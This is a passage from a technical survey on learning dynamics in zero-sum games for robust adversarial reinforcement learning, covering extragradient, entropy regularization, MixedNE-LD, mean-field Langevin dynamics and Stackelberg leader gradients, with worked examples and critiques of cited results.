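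|r|² = (1 ± √(1 − 4η²))/2.

Both values are below 1, so both spirals run inwards. At η = 0.1 the methods compare as follows:

| Update | Gradients per player per step | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 145 times the start |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.7% of the start |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.6% of the start |

### The Minty condition

To see which other games this works for, let F(z) = (∂f/∂x, −∂f/∂y), so that the players' combined update is a step along −F. Let L be the largest rate at which F changes, z̃ the trial point and z\* an equilibrium. If the variables have no limits, one extragradient step satisfies

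|z′ − z\*|² ≤ |z − z\*|² − (1 − η²L²)|z − z̃|² − 2η⟨F(z̃), z̃ − z\*⟩.

The middle term reduces the distance whenever η is below 1/L. The last term does no harm if

⟨F(z), z − z\*⟩ ≥ 0 for every z.

This is the Minty condition. It means the players' combined direction never points away from z\*, though it may point sideways, as it does everywhere in the game xy.

Convex-concave games with an equilibrium meet the Minty condition. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) credits Korpelevich with proving that extragradient converges in all such games. The last iterate's error falls in proportion to 1/√t, according to proofs cited in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games* (2023). The classical argument also proves convergence in games that meet the Minty condition but are not convex-concave, though it gives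 no rate.

### A two-action game that breaks the proof

Daskalakis and colleagues show that the Minty condition fails in a Markov game with one state and two actions per player. It is a case of von Neumann's ratio game, in which the expected total cost is the expected cost of a round divided by the probability that the game stops after it. One choice of their parameters gives these rules:

| | Adversary plays 1 | Adversary plays 2 |
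|---|---|---|
| Protagonist plays 1 | cost −1, stops with probability 1/2 | cost 1/4, stops with probability 1/2 |
| Protagonist plays 2 | cost −1/4, always stops | cost 0, always stops |

Let p and q be the probabilities with which the protagonist and the adversary play action 1. The total cost is

V(p, q) = [−pq + (p − q)/4] / (1 − p/2).

The equilibrium is p = q = 0. At p = q = 1, the slope of V is −3.5 in p and −2.5 in q. The protagonist therefore raises p, away from the equilibrium, at a rate of 3.5, while the adversary lowers q towards it at a rate of 2.5. The product in the Minty condition is −3.5 + 2.5 = −1, so the condition fails. Daskalakis and colleagues add that it also fails for every other choice of z\*.

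Daskalakis and colleagues ran extragradient with a learning rate of 0.01 from p = q = 1, inside the region where the condition fails, and it still converged readily to the equilibrium. It also converged in a second, randomly generated ratio game where the condition fails even arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, though more slowly and with oscillations. Random games with several states gave similar results. *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022) also reports good convergence on a ratio game of this difficult kind. Daskalakis and colleagues' experiments led them to pose the open problem of whether extragradient with a constant learning rate has last-iterate convergence in every ratio game whose stopping probability stays above some positive number.

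### What has become of the open problem

One approach is to replace the condition with a weak Minty condition, which allows a negative product as long as it is small compared with the squared size of the gradient. *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (2020) gives a ratio game that fails the original condition but meets the weak one. However, its algorithm is for unconstrained variables, and probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1.

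Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller*, change the learning rate instead. In the example above, only the protagonist's action affects how long the game lasts. Suppose we multiply its slope by the stopping probability, 1 − p/2. A short calculation then gives

(1 − p/2) · p · ∂V/∂p = V(p, q) − V(0, q),

−q · ∂V/∂q = V(p, 0) − V(p, q).

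The two right-hand sides add up to V(p, 0) − V(0, q). At a saddle point neither player gains by deviating alone, so V(p, 0) ≥ V(0, 0) ≥ V(0, q), and the sum cannot be negative. At p = q = 1, the sum is −1.75 + 2.5 = 0.75. The protagonist's push away from the equilibrium was too strong only because a long game magnifies its gradient.

In games with many states, Anagnostides and colleagues divide the controlling player's gradient in each state by the expected number of visits to that state. With optimistic updates, at least one of the first O(1/ε²) iterates is within ε of an equilibrium. This only partly answers the open problem, because it changes the algorithm, requires a single player to control the transitions, and does not guarantee that the last iterate is that close. The single-controller assumption fails in a robot simulation, where both players' forces move the robot. No full answer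 seems to have appeared.

### A critic that changes slowly

The ratio game is awkward because the stopping probability sits in a denominator. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, remove the denominator by treating future costs as fixed numbers. A critic stores an estimate V(s) of the value of each state. In state s, the players then face a one-round game with payoffs

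Q(a, b) = cost(s, a, b) + γ · E[V(next state)],

where γ is the discount factor. As long as V stays fixed, this game is bilinear in the players' probabilities, and optimistic updates converge on it.

V has to change eventually, because the first guess is wrong. If it followed the current policies immediately, rapid policy changes in later states would keep altering the payoffs in earlier ones. Wei and colleagues therefore update it by

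V(s) ← (1 − αₜ)V(s) + αₜ · (value of the current play in state s),

with αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t) and H = 2/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, αₜ falls from 1 to about 0.1 after 1,800 rounds and to 0.01 after about 20,000. The policies keep a constant learning rate and so have more and more time to adapt to each version of the payoffs.

With exact payoffs, the squared distance between the last policies and the set of equilibria falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. Both players follow the same rules, and neither has to learn more slowly than the other. A player using the method also approaches a best response if its opponent stops learning. However, the constants are poor. The permitted learning rate is 10⁻⁴ · √((1 − γ)⁵/S) for S states, which is 10⁻¹⁰ for 100 states and γ = 0.99, and the error bound grows with the fourth power of the inverse of the learning rate.

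*Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) tests what the slow critic contributes. In a two-round game, "eager" updates, which always use the exact value of the current policies, converged much more slowly than smooth ones. RARL resembles the eager version because it estimates each player's gradient from runs of the current pair of policies. The test covers only one game, built for the purpose, so it is only weak evidence about robots.

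### Entropy regularization

Optimism damps the rotation between the players. Entropy regularization adds curvature to the game itself. Each player receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of its action probabilities,

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a),

which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. A player's best response then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(expected payoff/τ). In the bracing game f = xy, the bonuses add approximately (τ/2)x² − (τ/2)y² to the cost near the centre, the same kind of penalty that made the orbit spiral inwards in the earlier example.

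When both players respond in this way, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe players who make mistakes. In a one-round zero-sum game this equilibrium is unique. If there were two, their strategies would be interchangeable, so one player would have two different best responses to the same opponent. That is impossible because the entropy term is strictly concave, which makes each best response unique.

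The price is a bias. Suppose that a shove from the right costs an unprepared robot 3 instead of 1, while the other payoffs of the bracing game stay as they were. At the true equilibrium the robot braces right with probability 2/3 and the adversary shoves from the right with probability 1/3. The regularized equilibrium moves towards these values as the temperature falls:

| τ | Robot braces right | Adversary shoves from right | Duality gap in the original game |
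|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.689 | 0.466 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.677 | 0.346 | 0.046 |
| 0.01 | 0.668 | 0.334 | 0.005 |

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2023) gives a short proof of the general bound. At the regularized equilibrium, no player can raise their payoff plus bonus by deviating, so a deviation can raise the payoff by at most as much as it lowers the bonus. The bonus lies between 0 and τ log A for a player with A actions, which limits the gain in payoff to τ log A. In a two-player game, the duality gap is at most the sum of the two players' limits.

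### How the temperature sets the speed

Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, combine the entropy bonus with optimistic multiplicative updates. For a player with two actions, let ℓ be the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Each step sets

ℓ ← (1 − ητ)ℓ + η · (advantage of the first action over the second),

and the player measures the advantage against a prediction of the opponent's next strategy. Without the bonus, ℓ would add up all past advantages with equal weight, and the players could circle forever. The factor 1 − ητ makes old advantages fade.

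The last iterate then approaches the regularized equilibrium at a linear rate, and reaching an error of ε takes on the order of (1/ητ) log(1/ε) steps. Optimistic updates allow a moderate η that depends mainly on the largest payoff, whereas plain simultaneous updates would need η to shrink along with τ. With η = τ = 0.1, the error shrinks by roughly 1% per step, so removing 99.9% of it takes about 700 steps. With the same η and τ = 0.01, it takes about 7,000.

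To come within ε of an equilibrium of the original game, an engineer sets the temperature τ in proportion to ε, which slows convergence. Convergence then takes on the order of 1/ε steps, up to logarithmic factors, even if the original game has many equilibria. If the temperature is fixed instead, the players stop at a constant distance from the solution even with perfect gradients, as Wei and colleagues remark about another regularized method.

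For discounted Markov games, Cen and colleagues solve a regularized one-round game in each state and pass its value back to the preceding states. The number of steps is of order 1/((1 − γ)³ε) and depends on the numbers of states and actions only logarithmically. The discount factor makes the bias worse because small losses add up over a run. For a single player, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) bounds the loss by τ log A/(1 − γ). With 10 actions and γ = 0.99, this is 230τ, so guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires a temperature τ of about 0.0004. Cen and Chi also warn that entropy does not generally make the long-run value concave in the policy unless τ is unreasonably large, which is why the proofs work state by state.

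*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) extends the last-iterate guarantee to three or more players who interact in pairs over runs of fixed length. In the experiments, lowering the temperature increased the number of steps almost in proportion to 1/ε, as the theory predicts. All players know the rewards and transition probabilities in advance and see one another's policies.

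### Learning from payoffs alone

Under bandit feedback, each player sees only the state, its own action and its own payoff. Zhang proves the best rate for this setting, with the duality gap of the current policies falling in proportion to t^(−1/4) after t steps, up to logarithmic factors. In 2023, Cai and colleagues had proved a rate of t^(−1/(9+ν)) under the same assumptions, for any fixed ν > 0. Halving the gap takes 16 times as much data at Zhang's rate and more than 512 times as much at the earlier one. Both guarantees hold at every step of a single long run, so an engineer could stop training at any time.

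Cai and colleagues' critic had two conflicting jobs. It had to average out the noise in the payoffs, which calls for quick updates, and it also defined the one-round games that the policies were learning, which calls for slow ones. Zhang gives the jobs to separate estimates:

1. The run consists of stretches called covers, each of which ends once the players have visited every state. During a cover, the value estimates w and the temperature stay fixed, so each policy gets at least one update before its target moves.
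2. At each visit, the player estimates its payoff by dividing the observed result by the probability of the action it took. An action with probability 0.001 multiplies the noise by 1,000. A log-barrier penalty, −Σ log π(a), therefore replaces the entropy bonus and pushes harder against very small probabilities.
3. A separate moving average z quickly follows the observed results.
4. At the end of the cover, w moves towards z, but only by a capped amount. The temperature also falls, more slowly if w and z are still far apart.

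The result relies on a hitting-time assumption that the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some number L, whatever fixed policies the two players use. The players don't need to know L. But the assumption excludes both a robot that cannot get up after a fall and the robot from the previous section that learns never to fall.

Zhang's full bound is proportional to

(A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4) / [(1 − γ)^(9/4) (t + 1)^(1/4)],

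where A and B are the players' numbers of actions. With two actions each, L = 100 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100. A guaranteed gap of 1 would take about 3 × 10²² steps, before constants and logarithms. The exponent leaves little room for improvement, since Zhang cites a lower bound of the same order for games with a single state. That limit applies to players who cannot see each other's actions, however, and Zhang notes that faster rates are possible when they can. In robust training one engineer runs both players in a simulator and can record everything, so the bandit restriction is unnecessary.

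### A curriculum of increasingly rational adversaries

Reddi and colleagues applied the temperature idea to deep adversarial training in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2024). They start the adversary at a high temperature, so that it acts largely at random, and lower the temperature as training goes on. The protagonist therefore faces mild, varied disturbances before precise ones.

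The one-step game with cost (u + w)² − w²/2 and forces between −1 and 1 illustrates the effect of such a curriculum. With a fully rational adversary, full best responses made both players flip from side to side. At temperature τ, the adversary draws w with a probability density proportional to exp(cost/τ), and the protagonist answers with u = −E[w]. Near u = 0, each exchange multiplies u by −2Var(w)/τ. At τ = 1 this factor is −0.76, so the flips die out and the protagonist settles at u = 0, the correct answer. Below τ ≈ 0.79 the factor has magnitude above 1 and the flipping returns.

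Lowering the temperature therefore does not make the original problem easy. The protagonist can reach the right control while the adversary still acts largely at random, but to stay there it must take smaller steps as the adversary becomes less random. At τ = 0.1, the protagonist can move at most about 12% of the way to its best response in each step.

### From finite games to continuous control

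The last-iterate theorems for Markov games assume finitely many states and actions, with a separate set of action probabilities for each state. An engineer could divide a robot's forces into levels, but six motors with 21 levels each give about 86 million joint actions. The entropy bias would grow only to 18τ, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of joint actions, but Zhang's bound grows in proportion to that number. No table could hold the probabilities for every state.

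The entropy bonus also works differently with continuous policies. A standard neural policy samples its force from a normal distribution, whose entropy depends on its spread, not its mean. If two such players with means m and n play the game xy, the expected cost is mn whatever their spreads are. The bonus makes both players noisier, but their means still circle under plain gradient steps. In the linear-quadratic game with runs of fixed length, the bonus also adds noise to both players' actions but leaves the equilibrium gains K and L unchanged. At any temperature, the adversary still has no best response to a protagonist that violates the Riccati condition.

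## Does it help to learn a distribution over policies?

Entropy regularization randomizes a policy's actions. A player can also randomize over whole policies by keeping a probability distribution over its network's weights. This makes any zero-sum game bilinear, but with infinitely many strategies.

### A bilinear game over networks

Let θ be the protagonist's parameters and ω the adversary's. If the players draw them from distributions p and q, the expected return is

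F(p, q) = E over θ ∼ p and ω ∼ q of J(θ, ω).

F is linear in p for fixed q and linear in q for fixed p, whatever the shape of J as a function of the weights. The game is like matching pennies with a continuum of actions, each of which is a complete network. This removes false equilibria, because if any network does better against q than the protagonist's current mixture does on average, shifting a little probability to that network raises F. The players can still cycle, as they do on f = xy, which is also bilinear.

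### Mirror descent and Langevin dynamics

Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2018), in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks*, solve this game with mirror descent, which is multiplicative weights extended to a continuum of strategies:

p_{t+1}(θ) ∝ p_t(θ) · exp(η · average of J(θ, ω) over ω ∼ q_t),

q_{t+1}(ω) ∝ q_t(ω) · exp(−η · average of J(θ, ω) over θ ∼ p_t).

With η = 0.1, if one network scores 1 higher than another against the current adversaries, its probability relative to the other grows by about 10% per round. The error of the average distributions falls as 1/√T with the number of rounds T, or as 1/T for an extragradient version with exact derivatives.

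The theorem bounds how far F is from the value of the game, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the duality gap. In the bracing game, x = 0 and y = 1 give the right value but a gap of 1. The bound also grows with the relative entropy between the equilibrium and the starting distributions. This relative entropy is infinite if the starting distributions are spread continuously and the equilibrium puts positive probability on single points, as it does on the adversary's choices of 1 and −1 in the one-step game.

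No computer can store a general distribution over network weights, so Hsieh, Liu and Cevher draw samples instead. From a uniform start, the updates combine into

p_T(θ) ∝ exp(G(θ)), where G(θ) = η · Σ over t < T of the average of J(θ, ω) over ω ∼ q_t.

Langevin dynamics draws approximate samples from such a distribution by adding noise to gradient ascent:

θ ← θ + γ∇G(θ) + √(2γ) · ε · ξ,

where ξ is a standard normal vector. With small steps and a long enough run, the visited points have a density proportional to exp(G(θ)/ε²). The noise level ε = 1 gives the required distribution, and a smaller ε concentrates the samples near the highest peaks of G.

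This procedure takes a lot of computation because G involves the opponents from every earlier round. The work grows as T², so 10,000 rounds require about 50 million comparisons between a round and an earlier one. To reduce this, Hsieh, Liu and Cevher replace each distribution with a running mean of its samples, which they call a heuristic. They tested this version on images, but the convergence rates do not cover it. They judged the images by eye and found them better than those from standard optimizers.

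### The MixedNE-LD algorithm

Kamalaruban and colleagues apply the simplified method to robust reinforcement learning under the name MixedNE-LD. The designer chooses a learning rate η, a noise level ε, a number of inner steps K and a damping factor β. Starting from random θ₁ and ω₁, round t goes as follows:

1. Copy θ_t into a sample θ and a running mean θ̄, and copy ω_t into ω and ω̄.
2. Move the protagonist's sample against the frozen adversary: θ ← θ + η∇J(θ, ω_t) + √(2η) · ε · ξ, with the gradient taken in θ.
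3. Move the adversary's sample against the frozen protagonist: ω ← ω − η∇J(θ_t, ω) + √(2η) · ε · ξ′, with the gradient taken in ω and fresh noise ξ′.
4. Update the means: θ̄ ← (1 − β)θ̄ + βθ and ω̄ ← (1 − β)ω̄ + βω.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have run K times.
6. Set θ_{t+1} = (1 − β)θ_t + βθ̄ and ω_{t+1} = (1 − β)ω_t + βω̄.

After the last round, the algorithm returns one θ and one ω. When K = 1, the two averaging steps reduce to

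θ_{t+1} = θ_t + β²[η∇J(θ_t, ω_t) + √(2η) · ε · ξ].

With β = 0.9, this is simultaneous gradient descent-ascent with noise and steps 19% shorter.

The output is a damped average of weights, not a mixture of policies, and the difference can be large. In the counterexample for Tessler and colleagues' noisy model, the protagonist does well by playing 1 or −1 at random. The mean of these actions is 0, but if the protagonist plays 0, the adversary can also play 0 and hold the reward to 0. Kamalaruban and colleagues use this noisy model in their robot experiments. They say they want more stable training, and they leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is a better goal than a pure one.

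### A polynomial with a trap

Their main example has one parameter per player:

J(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω,

where the protagonist maximizes over θ and the adversary minimizes over ω, both between −2 and 2. The only pure equilibrium is (0, 0), but every point with θω = 1/2 is also stationary. At those points J = −1/4, which is the worst the protagonist can do against that ω. It could earn 0 by moving to θ = 0.

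In continuous time, gradient descent-ascent follows

dθ/dt = −ω(1 − 2θω) and dω/dt = θ(1 − 2θω).

Writing θ = r cos φ and ω = r sin φ turns this into

dr/dt = 0 and dφ/dt = 1 − r² sin 2φ.

The distance r from the equilibrium never changes. If r is below 1, the angle φ always increases and the players circle forever. If r is above 1, the angle stops changing where sin 2φ = 1/r², which is the curve θω = 1/2. The players settle on the parts of that curve where |θ| is larger than |ω|.

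Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the flow is trapped if θω starts above 1/2. They add that it may instead converge to the equilibrium, depending on the start, but r is constant, so the flow cannot converge to the equilibrium from any other point. The flow is also trapped from some starts that their theorem doesn't cover. From (1.5, 0), for instance, θω starts at 0 but r is 1.5, so the players end up on the curve. Extragradient with finite steps can reach the equilibrium from nearby, since the game there resembles f = xy.

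Making the adversary faster does not remove this trap. For every θ of magnitude at least 1/4, the adversary's best response gives exactly −1/4, so the protagonist's worst case is flat and provides no gradient to follow. Scaling each player's gradient by its exact second derivative doesn't help either, because Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that θω then stays constant.

At θ = ω = 0.707, the gradient in θ is zero, but the protagonist could still escape this point by shifting probability between policies. Moving 1% of its probability to θ = −1 raises its expected return by about 0.015. Langevin steps can't make this jump because they move each sample only a short distance.

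The paper also states that the pure and mixed equilibria are the same, namely (0, 0). With distributions, the expected return is

E[θ²]E[ω²] − E[θ]E[ω].

If the adversary always plays 0, this is 0 whatever the protagonist does. If θ has mean zero, it is E[θ²]E[ω²], which the adversary cannot push below 0. So any mean-zero distribution of θ, such as 1 or −1 with equal odds, is a mixed equilibrium when paired with ω = 0. The mixed equilibrium is therefore not unique, but the value is always 0.

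### What the escape theorem proves

For MixedNE-LD, Kamalaruban and colleagues start on the curve, at θ₁ω₁ = 1/2, and take two undamped steps with K = 1 and ε = 1. They prove that the expected product is then

E[θ₃ω₃] = 1/2 − 4η²[η(θ₁² + ω₁²) + 14η²].

With η = 0.1 and θ₁ = ω₁ = 0.707, it falls from 0.5 to 0.4904. At the noise level in their simulations, ε = 0.01, the same calculation gives a fall of about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

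The paper describes the result as a decrease in the expected distance to the equilibrium, but a smaller product does not mean a smaller distance. Each noisy step adds 2η to the expected square of each parameter, and the gradient terms cannot offset this because they only rotate the point or push it outwards. Ignoring the limits at ±2, the two steps therefore raise the expected squared distance, θ² + ω², by at least 8η. In the example, it rises from 1 to at least 1.8. The theorem proves that the players leave the curve by a small amount on average, but not that they approach the equilibrium or reach it later.

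MixedNE-LD escapes the curve in the simulations, but probably for another reason. It takes K = 50 inner steps against a frozen opponent, while the competing methods take one step per turn. On the curve, the protagonist is at its worst response, so any deviation grows while ω is fixed. At θ = ω = 0.707 and η = 0.1, the deviation grows by 10% per step, which amplifies the noise to a typical size of about 1.1 after 50 steps. Plain descent-ascent with 50 steps per turn would also leave the curve after a small perturbation.

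### The robot experiments

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks: the walker, hopper, half-cheetah, swimmer, inverted pendulum, four-legged ant, humanoid and reaching arm. The adversary contributed a share δ = 0.1 of every action. They trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which a critic network predicts returns and each policy follows the gradient of that prediction. The two baselines were plain gradient descent-ascent and Extra-Adam, which combines extragradient with the Adam optimizer. Each run lasted 0.5 million environment steps, with five random seeds per task.

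After training, they changed the robots' mass or friction and measured the return. They report that MixedNE-LD was more robust than both baselines, including on the inverted pendulum, where Tessler and colleagues' method had failed. This robustness matters to engineers, but the tests don't measure whether training converged, because nobody trained a new adversary against the finished policies.

The comparison favours MixedNE-LD because, for each task, it uses the best of 24 noise settings for that method but the best of only 6 for each baseline. If the settings' scores differed only by chance, the best of 24 would still average about 0.7 standard deviations above the best of 6.

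MixedNE-LD also trains the players and the critic more on the same data. K starts at 1, rises to 2 after about 69,000 updates and reaches its maximum of 15 after about 271,000. If every environment step triggers one update, each player takes about 4.7 million gradient steps, compared with 0.5 million for plain descent-ascent.

The noise meanwhile halves about every 14,000 updates, so it is about a millionth of its starting level by the time K reaches 15. Sampling from a distribution would require substantial noise and many inner steps at the same time, and the algorithm never has both. On three of the eight tasks, the best starting noise was 10⁻⁴ or less, and the grid did not include zero noise. The two-player results therefore can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the extra gradient steps.

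A second set of runs made a fairer comparison by removing the adversary (δ = 0) and fixing K at 1, so that all methods did about the same amount of computation. The paper reports that DDPG with Langevin noise still matched or beat the adversarially trained baselines. This is better evidence that noise in the weights helps, but the benefit can't come from finding a mixed equilibrium, because these runs had no adversary.

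One possible explanation is that noise favours broad peaks of the return, where small changes to the policy reduce the return only slightly. Suppose one peak has height 10 and width 1, and another has height 9 and width 10. At a temperature of 1, the distribution proportional to exp(J/temperature) puts 79% of its probability on the broad peak, but at 0.1 it puts almost all of it on the tall one. The temperature in the experiments was ε², or at most 10⁻⁴, so any preference for broad peaks would have been very weak. The noise may instead have improved exploration early in training.

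### Many copies instead of one

Training many copies of each player approximates a distribution more closely. In *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2020) train n protagonists and n adversaries at once. Each copy follows its gradient averaged over all n opponents, plus Langevin noise. With n = 1, this is noisy descent-ascent. As n grows, the two sets of copies behave like smooth distributions p and q, whose motion is called mean-field Langevin descent-ascent.

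The noise has the same effect as an entropy bonus with temperature τ, so the only point where the distributions can stop is the regularized equilibrium:

p(θ) ∝ exp(average of J(θ, ω) over q / τ) and q(ω) ∝ exp(−average of J(θ, ω) over p / τ).

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that if the distributions converge, their limit is this pair. The pair's duality gap in the original game is roughly proportional to τ, up to logarithmic factors. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues do not prove that the distributions converge, and they note that Hsieh, Liu and Cevher's practical algorithm also lacks a theoretical analysis.

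The theory assumes the parameters lie in a bounded space without edges, such as a torus, where a parameter that leaves one side returns on the other. If the weights are unbounded, the regularized equilibrium may not exist. In the policy uvs, for example, so many pairs of weights produce the same actions that no probability distribution can give each pair the density the formula requires.

### Unequal speeds and averaged opponents

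The distributions are known to converge if the temperature is high relative to the gradients of J, but the equilibrium is then far from that of the original game. *Two-Scale Gradient Descent Ascent Dynamics Finds Mixed Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games* (Lu, 2022) proves that, at lower temperatures, they converge exponentially fast from general starting points if one player learns sufficiently faster than the other. J does not have to be concave or convex.

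The rate is of order τλ, where λ measures how quickly Langevin noise spreads a player's copies into their best-response distribution. The guaranteed λ is of order exp(−M/τ), where M is the largest absolute value of J. For M = 1, this is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ at τ = 0.1 and 2 × 10⁻⁹ at τ = 0.05. A lower λ also raises the speed ratio that the theorem requires when the adversary is the faster player. Lu proves that the players reach an equilibrium of the original game if the temperature falls in proportion to 1/log t. On that schedule, halving the temperature requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 units to a million.

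*Symmetric Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics for Distributional Minimax Problems* (Kim and colleagues, 2024) keeps the players' speeds equal but has each player respond to a weighted average of its opponent's past distributions. The average distributions then converge to the mixed equilibrium. This restores the memory of earlier opponents found in mirror descent, which MixedNE-LD mostly gives up to save computation.

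### The single-timescale problem

Wang and Chizat (2024), in *Open problem*, asked whether such changes are necessary, or whether the distributions always converge at equal speeds. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien answered in 2026 that they do not. In their counterexample, one player chooses x to minimize and the other chooses y to maximize

f(x, y) = αxy − x²/2 + x⁴/12 + y²/2 − y⁴/12.

Without the coupling term αxy, each player would do best at √3 or −√3. In the full game without noise, the players are at a mixed equilibrium when each chooses between these two values with equal odds. Each cloud of copies has to split between the two values to reach this equilibrium.

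If the clouds start out tightly packed, their centres m and n approximately follow

dm/dt = −αn + m − m³/3 and dn/dt = αm + n − n³/3.

For large α, the centres approach a circle of radius 2 and keep going round it. A copy's small deviation from m, the centre of the x cloud, changes at a rate of (1 − m²) times its size. Over a lap, m² averages about 2, so the deviations shrink on average, and weak noise can't spread the copies enough to split the cloud.

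Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien prove that the clouds keep circling forever if α is large enough, the temperature is low enough and the clouds start close to the cycle. In their simulations with 500 copies per player and α = 1.5, the clouds kept circling at a temperature of 0.25, but spread out and appeared to settle at 0.5.

The counterexample uses unbounded x and y, but Wang and Chizat asked about a torus. Seo, Shin and colleagues explain in *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (2026) that a smooth periodic version of f gives the same result on a torus. The answer to the global question is therefore no.

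Seo and colleagues prove that the distributions converge to the equilibrium exponentially fast if they start close to it. *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (Wang and Chizat, 2026) independently proves a similar result with an explicit rate. The rate is proportional to the temperature and to a constant that is small when the equilibrium has well-separated peaks, because copies then rarely cross between them.

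For a finite number N of copies, Seo and colleagues show that the clouds stay near the equilibrium, within an error that shrinks as N grows, for a time that grows exponentially with N. MixedNE-LD does not benefit from this guarantee, because a single set of weights per player cannot be close to an equilibrium spread over several policies.

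## Does it help to treat one player as the leader?

In deployment, the protagonist commits to its policy before any disturbance arrives. Game theorists model this order of play as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower plays its best response. Here the protagonist leads with parameters x and the adversary follows with parameters y. A Stackelberg equilibrium pairs an x that minimizes the worst-case cost Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y) with a best response y to that x.

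Such a solution exists under weak conditions. If both players' ranges of choices are closed and bounded and f is continuous, then Φ is continuous and has a minimum. A saddle point requires stronger conditions, because x must also be a best response to y. For example, the one-step game (u + w)² − λw² with λ below 1 has no saddle point, but u = 0 solves it when the protagonist leads.

In a zero-sum game, the leader does at best as well as it would by following, because the follower sees the leader's choice before making its own. The protagonist should still train as the leader because it will be in that position when deployed.

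### The leader's gradient

Write f_x and f_y for the gradients of f in the two players' parameters, and f_xy and f_yy for the matrices of second derivatives. If the adversary's best response r(x) lies inside its allowed range, then f_y = 0 at y = r(x). Differentiating this equation in x gives f_yx + f_yy r′(x) = 0, so

r′(x) = −f_yy⁻¹ f_yx.

By the chain rule, the leader's total gradient is

Df = f_x − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_y.

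The second term is called the implicit term because it comes from an equation that defines r only implicitly. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) let the leader follow Df while the follower uses its ordinary gradient.

When the adversary is exactly at its best response, f_y is zero and the implicit term vanishes. The term therefore only corrects for an adversary that lags behind. In the quadratic game f = (a/2)x² + cxy + (b/2)y², it gives

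Df = ax + cy − (c/b)(cx + by) = (a − c²/b)x.

The adversary's position has dropped out. If b is negative, this is the slope of Φ, so the protagonist descends its worst-case cost even before the adversary has caught up. Two earlier examples now come out right at equal learning rates:

- In −x² + 2xy − y²/2, Df = 2x, so the players converge to the local minimax point at the origin. Plain gradients move away from it.
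- In x² + 2xy + y²/2, Df = −2x, so the players leave the false equilibrium at the origin. Plain gradients settle there.

Fiez and colleagues prove that in any smooth zero-sum game, the only stationary points that attract these dynamics are strict local minimax points. At a stationary point, a small change in y has no first-order effect on Df, so the leader's stability does not depend on the follower's.

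Their convergence theorem for noisy gradients also requires the leader's learning rate to become negligible relative to the follower's. In a zero-sum game, a follower that fast keeps f_y close to zero, so the plain gradient points in almost the same direction as the gradient with the implicit term. The implicit term can therefore help most at moderate speed ratios, which the theorem does not cover.

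The term matters more when the players' costs are not exact opposites. Suppose the protagonist's cost is (x − 1)² + y and the follower, to minimize its own cost, always sets y = x. The plain gradient leaves out this response and leads to x = 1, at a cost of 1. The total gradient includes it and leads to x = 1/2, at a cost of 3/4. Speeding up the follower does not change either value of x.

### What the correction costs and where it fails

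For an adversary with n parameters, the matrix f_yy has n² entries, so 10,000 parameters mean 100 million entries. Conjugate gradient, an iterative method for solving linear equations, avoids storing the matrix because it only needs the matrix's product with a vector. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula*, find that five iterations are enough, which makes a leader update take about 7.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Total training time only doubles, because most of the ordinary training time is spent simulating the robot.

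The correction is undefined when f_yy has no inverse. This happens in f = xy, where f_yy = 0, and with most neural adversaries, whose objectives have flat directions. Implementations therefore replace f_yy with f_yy − λI for some positive λ (unrelated to the penalty in the one-step game). On f = xy, the leader's gradient becomes y + x/λ, and the new term damps the rotation. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, simultaneous updates shrink the distance to equilibrium by about 4.6% per step.

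But this fix can undo the guarantee. In x² + 2xy + y²/2, where f_yy = 1, the false equilibrium attracts the players again for every λ above 1, because the regularized formula then treats the adversary as if it were at its strongest attack when it is actually at its weakest. A λ large enough to keep the matrix safely invertible may also be large enough to cause this.

The formula for Df can also give the wrong slope when the adversary's force is limited. In the one-step game with penalty 0.5, the cost is u² + 2uw + w²/2. If u is small and positive, the adversary pushes at its limit, w = 1, and small changes in u do not alter that push. The correct slope is therefore the derivative with respect to u with w held fixed, which is 2(u + 1), and gradient descent moves u towards zero. The formula for Df gives −2u, so gradient descent using it moves u away from zero.

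*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, a 2023 paper on cooperating agents, avoids the inverse by modeling the attack as one gradient step and differentiating through that step. The leader then anticipates a small reaction instead of a best response.

### RRL-Stack

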